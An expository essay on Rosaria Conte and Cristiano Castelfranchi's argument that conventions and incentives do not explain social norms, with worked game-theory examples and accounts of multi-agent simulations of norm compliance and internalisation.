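# Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi on why conventions and incentives do not explain social norms

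## The two papers and the theories they criticise

A social norm is a rule that the members of a group expect one another to follow, such as queuing or keeping a promise. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists disagree about what such a rule consists of and why anyone keeps it. Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi, two cognitive scientists at Italy's National Research Council in Rome, addressed these questions in two papers, "From Conventions to Prescriptions" (1999) and "Are Incentives Good Enough to Achieve (Info)Social Order?" (2001). They wrote mainly for researchers on multi-agent systems, which are sets of programs that act on their own and affect one another. Many of these researchers explained a norm as a habit that persists because everyone expects it to, or as a rule that agents keep when breaking it would leave them worse off. Conte and Castelfranchi thought both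 explanations were incomplete.

### The authors and the occasion

Castelfranchi, born in Rome in 1944, was a researcher at the Council's Institute of Psychology from 1971 to 2001 and then directed its successor, the Institute for Cognitive Sciences and Technologies. His *Curriculum Vitae* traces the work on norms with Conte to an older interest in goals, which he defined as representations of a state of the world that guide what an agent does. Conte (1954–2016) studied philosophy in Rome and in 1999 worked in the division of the institute that Castelfranchi headed. The European Social Simulation Association, of which she had been president, gives her birth year as 1952 in its death notice, *Rosaria Conte (1952-2016)* (2016). LABSS, the social simulation laboratory she founded at the institute, counts about 160 articles and books by her. She died before today's language models existed, so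 any application of her work to them was made by other people.

"From Conventions to Prescriptions" appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law* in 1999. In it, Conte and Castelfranchi set out to connect conventions with prescriptions by treating norms as "cognitive objects", things that agents hold in mind. Their 2001 paper is a chapter in *Social Order in Multiagent Systems*, a volume that Conte edited with Chrysanthos Dellarocas. There they question how much incentives contribute to social order, meaning a pattern of interaction that serves the group's interests and that its members mostly keep to. They also predict that when punishment is uncertain, compliance will fall faster among agents that respond only to incentives than among agents that keep a norm because it is a norm.

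Both papers responded to designers' plans in the late 1990s for electronic marketplaces and other open systems, where programs with different owners would meet and have limited reason to trust one another. Conte (1999), in *Artificial social intelligence*, reviewed work on these systems and mentioned BargainFinder, an early shopping agent that a number of online CD stores banned because its aims did not suit them. A designer can settle such conflicts by building a convention into every agent as a limit on what it can do. Conte objected that this takes away the agents' autonomy, and argued that an autonomous agent must be able to reason about a convention and decide whether to accept or violate it.

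### Equilibria and conventions

The conventional account of norms comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each can keep left or right. If they choose the same side, they pass safely and each gets a payoff of 1. Otherwise, they block each other and each gets 0. The first number in each cell is the first driver's payoff.

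| | Second driver keeps left | Second driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First driver keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no one gains by changing their own choice alone. When both drivers keep right, either of them would drop from 1 to 0 by switching, so this is an equilibrium. Both keeping left is another, for the same reason. (If each tosses a fair coin, neither can do better by changing alone, but they fail to pass half the time.)

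Each driver's choice depends on which side they expect the other to take, because the payoffs do not favour either side. A driver who thinks that the other will keep right with probability *p* has an expected payoff of *p* from keeping right and 1 − *p* from keeping left, so keeping right is better whenever *p* is above one half. Once most drivers keep right, a newcomer who notices this has reason to do the same, and by doing so adds to the evidence for the next newcomer.

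The American philosopher David Lewis made this kind of self-supporting expectation the core of his theory of convention, which he published in 1969 and amended a few years later. Andrighetto, Tummolini and colleagues, in *A convention or (tacit) agreement betwixt us*, a 2009 paper of which Conte and Castelfranchi were co-authors, give the amended definition. A regularity in a population is a convention if it meets six conditions:

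1. Everyone conforms to it.
2. Everyone believes that the others conform.
3. That belief gives everyone a good and decisive reason to conform too.
4. Anyone who believes that nearly everyone conforms wants the others to conform as well.
5. At least one other regularity could have played the same role.
6. All of this is common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

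Driving on the right in Italy fits the definition. Italian drivers do it, expect it of each other, and have a very good reason to conform. Condition 4 holds because an Italian driver does not want anyone else to drive on the left, and condition 5 holds because driving on the left works just as well for the British. The regularity counts as a convention because of how it keeps itself going, whether it began by explicit agreement or by accident.

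In the 1969 version, the third condition involved a preference for conforming. Lewis replaced the preference with a reason because he wanted the theory to cover language. The hearer's part in language is to believe what the speaker says, and nobody can choose a belief by preferring it. The change allowed a single convention to include both speaking truthfully and trusting what one hears.

Lewis thought that his account of convention covered obligation. He called any convention "a norm which there is some presumption that one ought to conform to", and added that people tend to respond badly to those who break it. Andrighetto and colleagues report that he had two general grounds for the "ought". Someone who conforms acts in their own interest and does what other people want and reasonably expect. Lewis thought that people ought to do both, other things being equal.

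### Social laws for artificial agents

Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz brought this way of thinking into multi-agent systems in the 1990s. Their paper *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995) begins with mobile robots that share a space. A project at Stanford, where they worked, aimed to put about a hundred robots into one building, with different members of the department programming them. One programmer could not plan for all of them, especially as robots would come and go. If the robots had to resolve each conflict as it arose, they might have to negotiate or appeal to a central controller at every step. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed fixing some rules in advance. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, no two will meet head on, and they don't need to negotiate.

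They worked the idea out on an *n*-by-*n* grid, where two robots collide if they are on the same point at the same time. Their first traffic law is for robots that cannot sense each other. Every robot must keep moving along one fixed, snaking route that passes through every point and returns to its start, so the individual programmer has nothing to decide. No two robots can collide, but a robot may have to go nearly all the way round to reach the point just behind it, which takes 99 moves on a ten-by-ten grid.

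The second law is for robots that can detect others one step away. It lays a coarser grid of one-way streets over the original grid. Robots move right along odd rows and left along even ones, down odd columns and up even ones. At a junction, the robot that arrived first goes first, and if two arrive together, the one travelling along a column does. A more complicated rule governs movement inside the blocks between the streets. Robots still never collide, and their programmers can plan routes close to the shortest.

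A social law in this sense is a restriction on the actions open to an agent. The programmer gives up plans that involve driving on the left, and in return can count on the other robots not driving on the left either. This guarantee holds only if all the programmers obey, which Shoham and Tennenholtz assume in their 1995 paper. Their general question is whether a machine can work out a useful law, given what the agents can do and the goals they may have. They proved that this problem is NP-complete in general, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large case, and they identified conditions under which it becomes tractable. Galimullin and Kuijer, in *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions*, have since shown that the problem is still NP-complete when a law can make an action depend on much richer conditions, including what groups of agents can bring about.

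Two later papers are closer to Lewis. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the emergence of social conventions*, defined conventions within game theory, asked when they are consistent with individual rationality, and studied how they could emerge among agents without a designer. Tennenholtz (1998) treated a convention as a special kind of social law. A convention specifies one joint action, such as everyone keeping right, while a social law may rule out some actions and leave several others open. Tennenholtz was interested in "stable" laws, which make deviation irrational. With such a law, the designer no longer has to assume obedience, because self-interested agents will obey it.

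### Rules that agents keep because it pays

Nobody is tempted to cheat in the driving game, but people are tempted to break many other rules. A bus passenger who skips the fare still gets the ride, and is better off whatever the other passengers do. In *Emergence In the Loop* (2007), Andrighetto, Conte and Turrini describe sanctions as the usual remedy. Following a rule puts a person at a disadvantage, which gives them a rational motive to break it, and the sanction is meant to cancel that motive.

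The reasoning fits in one line. Let *g* be what an agent gains by cheating, *F* the penalty if someone catches it, and *p* the chance of being caught. An agent that cares only about its own payoff complies when

*p* × *F* > *g*.

If the fare is 3 and the fine is 10, the passenger pays the fare when the expected fine, 10*p*, is greater than 3, so when the chance *p* of meeting an inspector is above 0.3. At a chance of 0.2, the expected fine is 2, and riding without a ticket saves the passenger 1 on average. At 0.4, the expected fine is 4, and buying a ticket is cheaper.

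This assumes that a passenger who pays the fine keeps the 3 saved on the fare. If the inspector collects the fare as well, cheating gains 3 only on trips without an inspection, and the threshold falls to 3/13, or about 0.23. If the passenger does keep the 3, doubling the fine to 20 lowers the threshold from 0.3 to 0.15, and a rebate of 1 for every passenger with a ticket lowers it to 0.2. In each case passengers act on their own estimate of the chance of inspection, so a company that inspects often but out of sight may deter few of them.

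In the 2001 paper, Conte and Castelfranchi define an incentive as extra individual utility that an outside party attaches to an action that benefits the whole. This definition covers both fines and rebates. On this account, a norm affects behaviour by changing how much utility an agent gets from an action, and an agent that keeps a norm only when keeping it yields more utility than breaking it is an incentive-based agent.

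### Norms as prescriptions

Philosophers of law, by contrast, have mostly seen the typical norm as a prescription, a demand that someone act in a certain way because it is obligatory. The 1999 paper attributes this view to Hans Kelsen, H. L. A. Hart and Alf Ross.

Kelsen, an Austrian jurist, separated what the law requires from what people actually do. In Kelsen's system, a norm is valid because a higher norm authorised someone to make it. A parking rule binds drivers because a statute gave the city council the power to issue it, and the statute is valid because parliament passed it in the way the constitution lays down. Kelsen called the theory "pure". Daldoss explains in a doctoral thesis that this means it studies the formal structure of the law without judging the values the law may contain.

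Hart, a British philosopher, distinguished rules from shared habits. People who follow a rule treat it as a standard, criticise those who depart from it, and think the criticism justified. Hart also distinguished obligations from threats. A bank clerk who hands over money at gunpoint has a strong motive to do so, but nobody would say the clerk had a duty to. Ross, a Danish legal realist, understood legal rules as directives addressed mainly to the courts. The three differed sharply over what makes a law valid, and Ross wanted to explain validity through facts about how judges think and behave. The 1999 paper groups them because all three take norms to be prescriptive.

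The paper argues that research on norms had split in two. In its terms, AI researchers and rational choice theorists held a "conventionalistic" view and legal philosophers a prescriptive one. Andrighetto, Conte and Turrini explain that the two sides disagree about where norms come from. Game theorists think norms grow out of repeated dealings between people who each follow their own interests, without needing an explicit agreement, while philosophers of law think an authority issues them. The 2007 paper places Shoham and Tennenholtz on the conventionalist side and says that the two views "have never been satisfactorily integrated".

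Conte and her colleagues were still repeating the diagnosis more than a decade after the first paper. *Introduction to the special issue* (Andrighetto, Conte and colleagues, 2012) described "a major dichotomy" between norms as regularities and norms as prescriptions. *Self-governance by Transfiguration* (2014), presented at a conference on deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, described a similar "polarity" and tried to connect learned behaviour to explicit prescriptions. In 1999, Conte and Castelfranchi had connected the two through the agent's mind, arguing that an agent has to recognise a norm as a demand before it can adopt the norm as a reason to act.

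## The argument that a stable convention is not yet a prescription

Conte and Castelfranchi wanted to connect conventions with prescriptions, so they first had to say how the two differ. From the mid-1990s, they counted a rule as a social norm only if it came with a request to observe it. An equilibrium contains no such request. If conventions and norms are different, each should be able to exist without the other.

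### Conventions without norms, and norms without conventions

Southwood and Eriksson (2011), in *Norms and Conventions*, describe a group of friends who meet for lunch every Friday at noon at Imelda's Inn. Another place or time would have suited them just as well, but each goes there because the others do, and they all know this, so the lunch is a convention. The friends also loathe any social arrangement that binds them. They enjoy the lunches only because everyone understands that nobody has to come, and they would stop meeting if they began to feel that they ought to turn up.

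Lewis would say that each friend still has a presumptive reason to come, since coming suits everyone. Southwood and Eriksson reply that the friends need not see such a reason as an obligation, and that the others would not think badly of someone who stayed away. Likewise, they argue that people who believed nothing was ever obligatory could still all drive on the same side of the road.

For the opposite case, they imagine a Moldova where people accept that nobody may urinate in a public swimming pool, but most do it anyway. Those who do it feel guilty, and are shocked when they catch anyone else. Each assumes that other people generally refrain, so they still regard the rule as an established custom. This Moldova has a norm without the regular behaviour that a convention requires.

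Both examples are invented, so they show that norms and conventions can exist separately but not how often they do. Southwood and Eriksson accept that open defiance usually ends a norm. If the French all started calling strangers *tu*, the rule requiring *vous* would not last long. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives a real example in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006). The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that the Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers, mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help they would have to repay. They also hunted alone and in secret to avoid having to share their catch. Their norms of reciprocity shaped what they did, even though an observer would rarely have seen anyone comply.

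A demand can also come before any regularity. In 2007, Andrighetto and colleagues defined norm innovation as the intended introduction of a norm, which requires somebody who wants it to exist and spread. Suppose customers at a bakery have always crowded round the counter, and one morning the baker puts up a sign telling them to take a number. Nobody has taken a number there before, but anyone who reads the sign knows what the baker requires.

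The 2007 paper says that conventionalists can easily explain why social rules multiply but struggle to explain how they change, "other than by mutation". This claim seems too strong, because Lewis allowed conventions to begin by explicit agreement, and the sign could start one by changing what customers expect of each other, but only if they understand it as a demand and think others will too. Conte and Castelfranchi wanted to explain that understanding.

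### Why sanctions do not close the gap

According to Andrighetto and colleagues, earlier researchers had found only one link between conventions and norms, the sanction. But a robber's threat changes payoffs in the same way as a sanction. In the bus passenger's calculation, *F* could be an inspector's fine or the money that a thug takes from people who disobey him. If the amount and the probability are the same, an agent that considers only payoffs will treat the two alike.

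People react differently to being fined and being robbed. A fare-dodger who accepts a fine as legitimate may feel at fault and think other fare-dodgers should pay too, while a robbery victim has neither reaction. The 2007 paper addresses how to model agents that can distinguish a norm-based sanction from mere coercion. Such agents cannot tell the two apart by the size of the penalty.

Castelfranchi (2013), in *Cognitivizing “Norms”. Norm Internalization and Processing*, gives part of an answer by arguing that norms are impersonal. The official who enforces a norm does not act in their own name and treats the offender as a member of a class. Uniforms and official documents help signal this. The sanction also conveys that the act was wrong, which Castelfranchi thinks matters more than the loss it imposes.

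This explains how people recognise a claim to authority, but not what makes the claim good. Castelfranchi calls the historical change from the prince's thugs to policemen fundamental, but adds that there is something sham about it. The 2007 paper left open who must issue a prescription for people to perceive it as a norm.

### From a demand to an action

In *The Mental Path of Norms*, Conte and Castelfranchi (2006) say norms have a social side and a mental side. On the social side, they treat norms as a kind of impersonal command. The mental side is what happens in the mind of a person who meets such a command, and Castelfranchi's 2013 paper breaks this into steps. Suppose Marta has just moved to a town where customers at the bakery stand in line. She walks straight to the counter, and a man says, "There's a queue."

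1. **She recognises a norm.** The man could be asking a favour or trying to bully her. But he doesn't mention himself, and the other customers nod, so she takes it that he is stating a rule.
2. **She forms a normative belief.** She now believes that customers in this bakery must wait in line.
3. **She sees that it concerns her.** The rule covers people who want to buy something, and she does. If she were delivering flour, it would not apply.
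4. **She adopts a goal.** Because of the rule, she now has the goal of waiting her turn.
5. **She decides.** Her bus leaves in four minutes, and she has to choose between catching it and keeping the rule.
6. **She acts.** She goes to the back of the line. She could still break the rule by accident, for example by misjudging where the line ends.
7. **She passes the rule on.** The next morning, she tells another newcomer that there is a queue.

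The fourth step is the one that an account based on payoffs leaves out. In Castelfranchi's definition, *x* adopts a goal of *y*'s when *x* comes to have that goal because *x* believes that *y* has it. With a norm, the goal concerns a whole class of people:

*x* believes that *y* has the goal that every member of class *C* does action *A*.

In the example, *x* is Marta, *y* is whoever stands behind the rule, *C* is the bakery's customers and *A* is waiting in line. Marta belongs to *C*, so she derives a goal for herself. But she has adopted the goal that *every* customer should wait, so she also minds when somebody else pushes in. Castelfranchi uses this to explain why people who are subject to a norm start to enforce it, although nobody has appointed them.

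Marta can form the goal of following the norm and still break it. According to Castelfranchi, she may drop the goal because it conflicts with another norm, such as a duty to help someone who has fainted, or because she discovers that she can't comply. She may also put a personal goal first, like catching the bus. At this point, the chance and severity of punishment matter, as do any guilt she expects to feel and the value she places on respecting norms. Incentives therefore help determine whether she complies, but she doesn't learn from them that there is a norm.

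People can also do the same thing for different reasons. Castelfranchi imagines an old man on a bus who thinks he has a right to a seat. Another passenger may get up because the bus has reached their stop, because they pity him, or because he has offered them two dollars. He gets the seat each time, but nobody has acknowledged his right. Afterwards, he owes thanks to a passenger who got up out of pity, but he would owe nothing to one who got up out of respect for his right.

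Castelfranchi goes further and says that a norm ideally requires people to obey out of respect for its authority, not out of fear, friendship or even agreement with its purpose. That may be true of a general's orders, but it is a strange claim about a bakery queue. Marta knows what the queue is for, and the other customers probably don't care why she joins it.

She also doesn't have to reason through every step each morning. Bicchieri stresses that people often comply with norms automatically, and Castelfranchi agrees. He treats such routines as shortcuts that let people skip the reasoning and return to it when they need to. A driver stops at a red light without thinking, but may start thinking about the rule when an ambulance behind needs to pass.

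### How a convention becomes a prescription

Southwood and Eriksson conclude that conventions serve to help people coordinate, while norms serve to make them accountable to one another. Conte and Castelfranchi also distinguished the two, but wanted to explain how a convention can become a norm.

Suppose the bakery's customers first lined up only because it was quicker than jostling. Each believed the others would line up and also wanted them to. Castelfranchi and Tummolini (2003) call this combination of a belief and a matching goal a positive expectation, and argue that it already contains an implicit prescription. The prescription becomes explicit when someone pushes in and the others complain. When Marta arrives later, she sees the line as a rule and doesn't need to know that it began as a convenience. Conte, Andrighetto and Campennì, in *The Immergence of Norms in Agent Worlds*, call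 this entry of a social pattern into people's minds "immergence" and describe a program, EMIL-A, that models it.

If conventions contain implicit prescriptions, they may create obligations too. In their 2009 paper on tacit agreement, Andrighetto and colleagues accept that conventions create obligations, but are not satisfied with Lewis's explanation, which appeals to what others want and reasonably expect. Suppose Alice wants Bob to do something, and expects him to because John, whom she trusts, has told her that Bob will. Bob did nothing to create her expectation, so it is unclear why it should bind him. A driver is in much the same position as Bob when a stranger expects them to keep right.

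Conte and Castelfranchi argue that people who follow a convention rely on one another. When two drivers approach each other and keep right, each trusts the other to do so. If neither objects, and silence in that setting would normally confirm what the other expects, they have tacitly agreed. Conte and Castelfranchi also assume that the drivers share a value of not being hostile to each other. In the 2011 version, Andrighetto and colleagues say that a moral principle of reliability turns this reliance into obligations and rights.

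This is a substantial concession. According to the 2011 version, conventions "always" involve reliance with normative consequences, which is hard to reconcile with the example of the friends at Imelda's Inn. They count on one another to turn up, but have made it clear that nobody has to, so no one could take a friend's silence as a commitment. Either the friends have an obligation that none of them recognises, or "always" is too strong. But the original distinction still holds in a weaker form, because the obligation comes from the moral principle and from how people interpret silence, and neither is among the payoffs of the driving game.

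### Replies from game theory

Castelfranchi debated these questions with the game theorist Ken Binmore on a panel at a 1997 workshop. In the published report, *Rationality in Multi-Agent Systems* (Binmore, Castelfranchi and colleagues, 1998), Castelfranchi calls decision theory an "empty shell" because it specifies how agents should choose, given their motives, but not what those motives are. He complains that economists claim to accept this and then assume that everyone is selfish and wants profit. An agent can be both rational and altruistic. To make agents serve a group, one can offer them external incentives or give them motives such as sympathy and group identity, and human societies do both.

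Binmore argues that a workable society "cannot rely on people being saints". People respond to incentives, so only equilibria can last as social contracts. In his view, the things sociologists regard as properties of society as a whole are mostly conventions for settling on one equilibrium out of many.

These positions are closer than they sound. Binmore is right that people will eventually abandon a norm that keeps requiring more of them than they are willing to give. But how much they are willing to give depends on their motives, which decision theory does not specify, so a population with a strong sense of duty can sustain arrangements that would collapse among egoists.

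The economist Herbert Gintis compared a norm to a choreographer who observes something about the world and tells each player what to do. Lahno (2016), in *Norms as Equilibria*, a survey of rational-choice accounts of norms, explains the idea with traffic lights. Two drivers approach a crossing. A driver who stops gets 1, and a driver who goes gets 2 if the other stops. If both go, they crash and each gets 0. The lights give green to one road at a time, and both are briefly red in between.

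A driver who sees green should go, because the other driver has a red light and will stop. A driver who sees red cannot tell whether the other light is red as well. If the chance of that is *q*, going is worth 2*q* on average and stopping is worth 1, so stopping is at least as good as going when *q* is no more than one half. Suppose each road has green for 40 seconds per cycle and both have red for a total of 10. A driver then sees red for 50 seconds, and for 10 of them the other light is also red, so *q* is 0.2 and going is worth only 0.4.

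All this assumes that each driver expects the other to obey, and Gintis acknowledges that game theory does not explain where this shared expectation comes from. Lahno describes an impasse in which each person has a reason to follow the norm only if the others will, and the others are in the same position. If enough people were known to follow the norm simply because it is the norm, everyone else would have a reason to expect compliance. Gintis's account may therefore depend on people who think the way Conte and Castelfranchi describe.

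Bicchieri builds more of this into her theory. Like Conte and Castelfranchi, she separates social norms from conventions, because social norms often go against people's narrow self-interest. She argues that people prefer to follow a social norm if they expect enough others to follow it and believe that enough others expect them to. When these conditions hold, the norm changes the strategic game they face.

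Lahno illustrates the change with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players can cooperate or defect. If one player defects alone, the other gets 0 instead of 3. Bicchieri's model multiplies this loss by a weight *k*, which reflects how much a player cares about breaches of the norm, and subtracts the result from that player's payoff. The table shows the payoffs when *k* is 1 for both players.

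| | Original payoffs | Payoffs with the norm |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **Only the first cooperates** | 0, 5 | −3, 2 |
| **Only the second cooperates** | 5, 0 | 2, −3 |
| **Both defect** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the original game, a player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other player does. With the norm, a player whose partner cooperates gets 3 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. More generally, defecting against a cooperator is worth 5 − 3*k*, so cooperating is the better reply when *k* is above two thirds. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so the players must also expect each other to cooperate.

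Lahno points out that Bicchieri's "normative expectations" are factual beliefs about what other people think. Marta could believe that everyone in the bakery thinks she should queue without thinking so herself. This objection is weaker than it seems, because Conte and Castelfranchi's normative belief is also a factual belief, that a norm exists. The difference is that in their account the belief can give Marta a new goal, while in Bicchieri's it changes which outcome she prefers.

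Southwood and Eriksson object to Bicchieri's use of conditional preference. Australians could all accept that nobody may go naked on the beach, yet all secretly prefer to go naked. They may have some wish to avoid disapproval, but it need not outweigh everything else they want. This is a problem for Bicchieri if she is defining what it is to accept a norm. It matters less for predicting behaviour, and she presents her definition as a "rational reconstruction" that should yield testable predictions, not as a description of how people deliberate.

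### Can duty be a payoff?

A game theorist could grant that people have a sense of duty and simply add it to the payoffs. Let *d* be the value that a bus passenger places on keeping the rule because it is the rule. The passenger now pays the fare when

*p* × *F* + *d* > *g*.

Suppose the fare and fine are the same as before and the chance of inspection is 0.2. A passenger who cares only about money rides without paying, because the expected fine of 2 is less than the fare of 3. A passenger whose *d* is 1.5 pays the fare, because the expected fine plus *d* is 3.5. Castelfranchi has little reason to object to the formula itself, because he said in 1998 that a rational agent can have any motive.

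But *d* records the motive without explaining how it arises. Suppose two passengers both have a *d* of 1.5, one because she thinks she is obliged to pay and the other because his neighbours would gossip. They behave identically on a normal day, but on a night bus with no neighbours aboard, she still pays and he doesn't. A modeller can set his *d* to zero at night, but must first know that it depends on his neighbours' gossip.

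Lahno makes a similar criticism of a well-known model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, which represents a concern for fairness by reducing a person's payoff when the outcome is unequal. Suppose one person has to divide a sum of money with another. The money might be a bonus for the divider's own work, or the other person's bonus, which the divider is only handing over. The amounts and rules are the same, but we would expect people to divide the money differently. The model can fit both cases only if someone changes the weights it gives to inequality, and nothing in the model explains the change.

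Lahno concludes that rational choice theory can represent norms consistently only with substantial additions from psychology and the behavioural sciences. In its pure form, Lahno argues, the theory cannot fully explain obligation. Lahno still finds it useful for identifying which patterns of behaviour a norm could sustain and for making predictions once someone has specified the norm.

This seems right, and it supports Conte and Castelfranchi more on explanation than on prediction. A bus company that only wants to know how many passengers will pay can estimate *d* from past behaviour and ignore where it comes from. Their account also has gaps. The 2007 paper says that norms can require people to believe or feel something, but that it is not yet clear whether people's minds really change in response. People may only know that they ought to change, in which case, the paper says, the norm acts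 like "any other incentive".

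## The case against incentives and its test in simulated agents

In the 2001 paper, Conte and Castelfranchi asked what happens to a norm when the sanctions behind it become unreliable. They defined incentives as coming from an outside party and supporting actions that benefit the group as a whole. A fine for riding a bus without a ticket counts as an incentive, because the bus company imposes it and all passengers depend on the fares. A fare-dodger's guilt does not count, because it comes from the fare-dodger, and neither does a robber's threat, because handing over a wallet benefits only the robber.

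They then compared two notions of a norm, each with its own kind of agent. In the first, a norm is an input that changes decisions through sanctions, and the agent is incentive-based. In the second, a norm is a prescription to do what is obligatory, and the agent is normative, able to recognise the norm and follow it because it is a norm.

When punishment is certain and heavy, incentive-based and normative agents both comply, and an observer could not tell them apart. When punishment is uncertain, Conte and Castelfranchi expected cheating to spread easily among incentive-based agents and compliance to fall fast, perhaps to the point of collapse. They expected compliance among normative agents to fluctuate or, at worst, decline gradually. They presented these as expectations, not experimental results.

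### How a collapse could happen

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 100 agents can each gain something by cheating. Their gains range from 0.1 to 10 in steps of 0.1. The penalty is 20, and an agent cheats when its gain is greater than the expected penalty. The chance of being caught is 0.45, but inspectors can catch only 4 cheaters a round, so the chance drops to 4 divided by the number of cheaters whenever that is lower.

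At a chance of 0.45, the expected penalty is 9, so the 10 agents who would gain more than 9 cheat. But with 10 cheaters, the inspectors' limit lowers the chance to 0.4. Each row of the table shows how the agents respond to the number of cheaters in the previous round.

| Cheaters this round | Chance of being caught | Expected penalty | Cheaters next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.400 | 8.00 | 20 |
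| 20 | 0.200 | 4.00 | 60 |
| 60 | 0.067 | 1.33 | 87 |
| 87 | 0.046 | 0.92 | 91 |
| 91 | 0.044 | 0.88 | 92 |
| 92 | 0.043 | 0.87 | 92 |

If 70 of the agents, spread evenly over the range of gains, comply whatever the odds, only 3 agents cheat at the start. The inspectors can cope with 3, so the number stays there. Even if the other 30 agents all cheated in one round, the number would fall back to 3 without extra enforcement. Far fewer than 70 such agents are enough to prevent the collapse. If just 2 of the 10 most tempted agents comply regardless, cheating stays at 8.

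Better enforcement can have the same effect. If the inspectors catch 5 cheaters a round instead of 4, the chance stays at 0.45 and the number of cheaters stays at 10. But they have to act early, because once 92 agents are cheating, catching 5 a round only brings the number down to 89. The inspectors would then have to catch 13 a round to get it back to 10.

Agents who comply whatever the odds are cruder than Conte and Castelfranchi's normative agents, which can weigh a norm against their other goals. Suppose instead that all 100 agents calculate, but each puts a value of 1.5 on keeping the rule. In this example, that modest sense of duty is enough to prevent any cheating at a chance of 0.45, but it would not restore full compliance after a collapse. If some shock made everyone cheat once, the number of cheaters would settle at 75.

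The collapse also depends on the inspectors' limit. If cameras kept the chance of being caught at 0.2 however many agents cheated, 60 incentive-based agents would cheat, and that number would hold steady. With 70 committed agents, the number of cheaters would be 18. Cheating would be more common among incentive-based agents, as Conte and Castelfranchi expected, but it would not spread. Their prediction of a collapse is therefore most plausible where cheaters make it harder to catch other cheaters.

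### Norm followers among cheaters

Before making this prediction, Conte and Castelfranchi had simulated agents that respect a norm and agents that do not. Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci studied who bears the burden when the two kinds live together in *Normative Reputation and the Costs of Compliance* (1998). Hales later rebuilt the model and set out its rules in detail in *Group Reputation Supports Beneficent Norms* (2002).

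Fifty agents move around a ten-by-ten grid in search of food. The grid always holds 25 items of food, each worth 20 units of strength. Moving uses 1 unit, and an attack takes 4 from both the attacker and the victim. An agent needs two turns to pick up and prepare food before eating it, and during that time a stronger neighbour can attack and take it. Each new item belongs to whichever agent is nearest when it appears.

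Blind agents attack any neighbour that has food. Strategic agents attack only if the neighbour is no stronger than they are. Normative agents apply the same test, but also leave a neighbour alone if it owns the food it is holding. When all 50 agents were of one type, Castelfranchi and colleagues got these averages:

| Population | Average strength | Inequality (standard deviation of strength) | Attacks |
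|---|---|---|---|
| **All normative** | 5585 | 604 | 3018 |
| **All strategic** | 4727 | 1775 | 4634 |
| **All blind** | 4287 | 1443 | 9235 |

The norm made the group stronger and more equal. In mixed groups, however, agents that followed the norm ended up weaker than those that didn't. When half the agents were normative and half were blind, the blind agents finished with a strength of 5221 and the normative ones with 4124. Strategic agents, which Castelfranchi and colleagues called cheaters, did even better against normative agents than blind agents did.

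Castelfranchi and colleagues then let the norm followers, now called respectful agents, remember who had attacked them over their own food. Respectful agents no longer respected the property of known cheaters. In another version, respectful neighbours also shared this information. The table compares the original figures with those of Hales, who had agents act one at a time in random order instead of all at once.

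| | Original: cheaters | Original: respectful | Hales: cheaters | Hales: respectful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No memory of cheats** | 5897 | 2634 | 5384 | 2800 |
| **Private memory** | 5973 | 3764 | 5329 | 2870 |
| **Shared reputations** | 4968 | 4734 | 4317 | 3880 |

Sharing reputations nearly closed the gap in the original simulation and greatly reduced it in Hales's replication. Private memory helped respectful agents a good deal in the original but hardly at all in the replication.

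Hales also let agents apply one reputation to a whole group. When one group was all cheaters and the other all respectful agents, the respectful agents did better, 4559 to 3730. After Hales swapped a single agent between the groups, the respectful agents did worse again, 3993 to 4146. One cheater was enough to give a whole group a bad reputation, and the respectful agents soon treated one another as cheaters.

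The simulation does not directly test the 2001 prediction. The agents never change type, so compliance cannot collapse or recover. Strategic agents compare their strength with their neighbour's and do not estimate the chance of a penalty. Respectful agents obey the norm because they are programmed to, so the simulation cannot explain why anyone would obey it.

If anything, the results give some support to Binmore, who argued that people will not keep following rules that leave them worse off. Castelfranchi and colleagues report that compliant agents never did as well as cheaters unless information was exchanged. The remedy was to make cheating less rewarding. If the agents had been able to copy whichever type was doing best, the norm followers might have disappeared before the question of uncertain punishment arose.

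### Agents that internalise a norm

Conte's group later wrote programs in which agents could come to hold a norm. One of these, EMIL-A, models how norms enter people's minds. It came out of a project in which Andrighetto and colleagues aimed to simulate how new norms arise, and it has separate modules for recognising a norm, adopting it as a goal and deciding whether to comply. In *Norm internalization in artificial societies* (2010), Andrighetto, Villatoro and Conte added a module for internalisation, the process by which keeping a norm stops depending on outside rewards and penalties, and called the new version EMIL-I-A. They cite the 1999 paper but not the 2001 one, though their experiment comes much closer to the 2001 prediction than the food simulation does.

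They compared three kinds of agent. Strategic agents know nothing about norms and learn by trial and error which action has worked best. The agents they call "normative" know that a norm exists and that violators may be punished, but break it whenever they estimate the chance of punishment at 30% or less. In the 2001 paper's terms, these "normative" agents are incentive-based, even though they know the norm.

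The third kind, the internaliser, is closer to what the 2001 paper calls a normative agent. It starts by calculating in the same way, but also keeps a score between 0 and 1 for the norm's salience, or how important the norm seems to be in the group. The score rises when the agent complies, sees others comply or sees someone reproach a violator. It falls when the agent defects or sees a defector go unpunished. Once the score is high enough and the agent has repeated its calculation often enough, the agent stops calculating and complies. If salience drops, it starts calculating again.

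In each run, 100 agents met in random pairs and played a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent could then give up 1 unit to take 4 from a partner who had defected. Ten agents held the norm from the start and told others about it. Andrighetto and colleagues varied the mix of internalisers and strategic agents among the other 90, and the chance that an attempted punishment would succeed.

In the most extreme case, punishment always worked until step 600 and never worked afterwards. The internalisers needed about 600 steps to internalise the norm, so they had only just done so when punishment stopped working. Cooperation remained stable if there were many internalisers. With only a few, the strategic agents' unpunished defections reduced the norm's salience, and the internalisers went back to calculating sooner. Populations with more internalisers also maintained order with fewer punishments.

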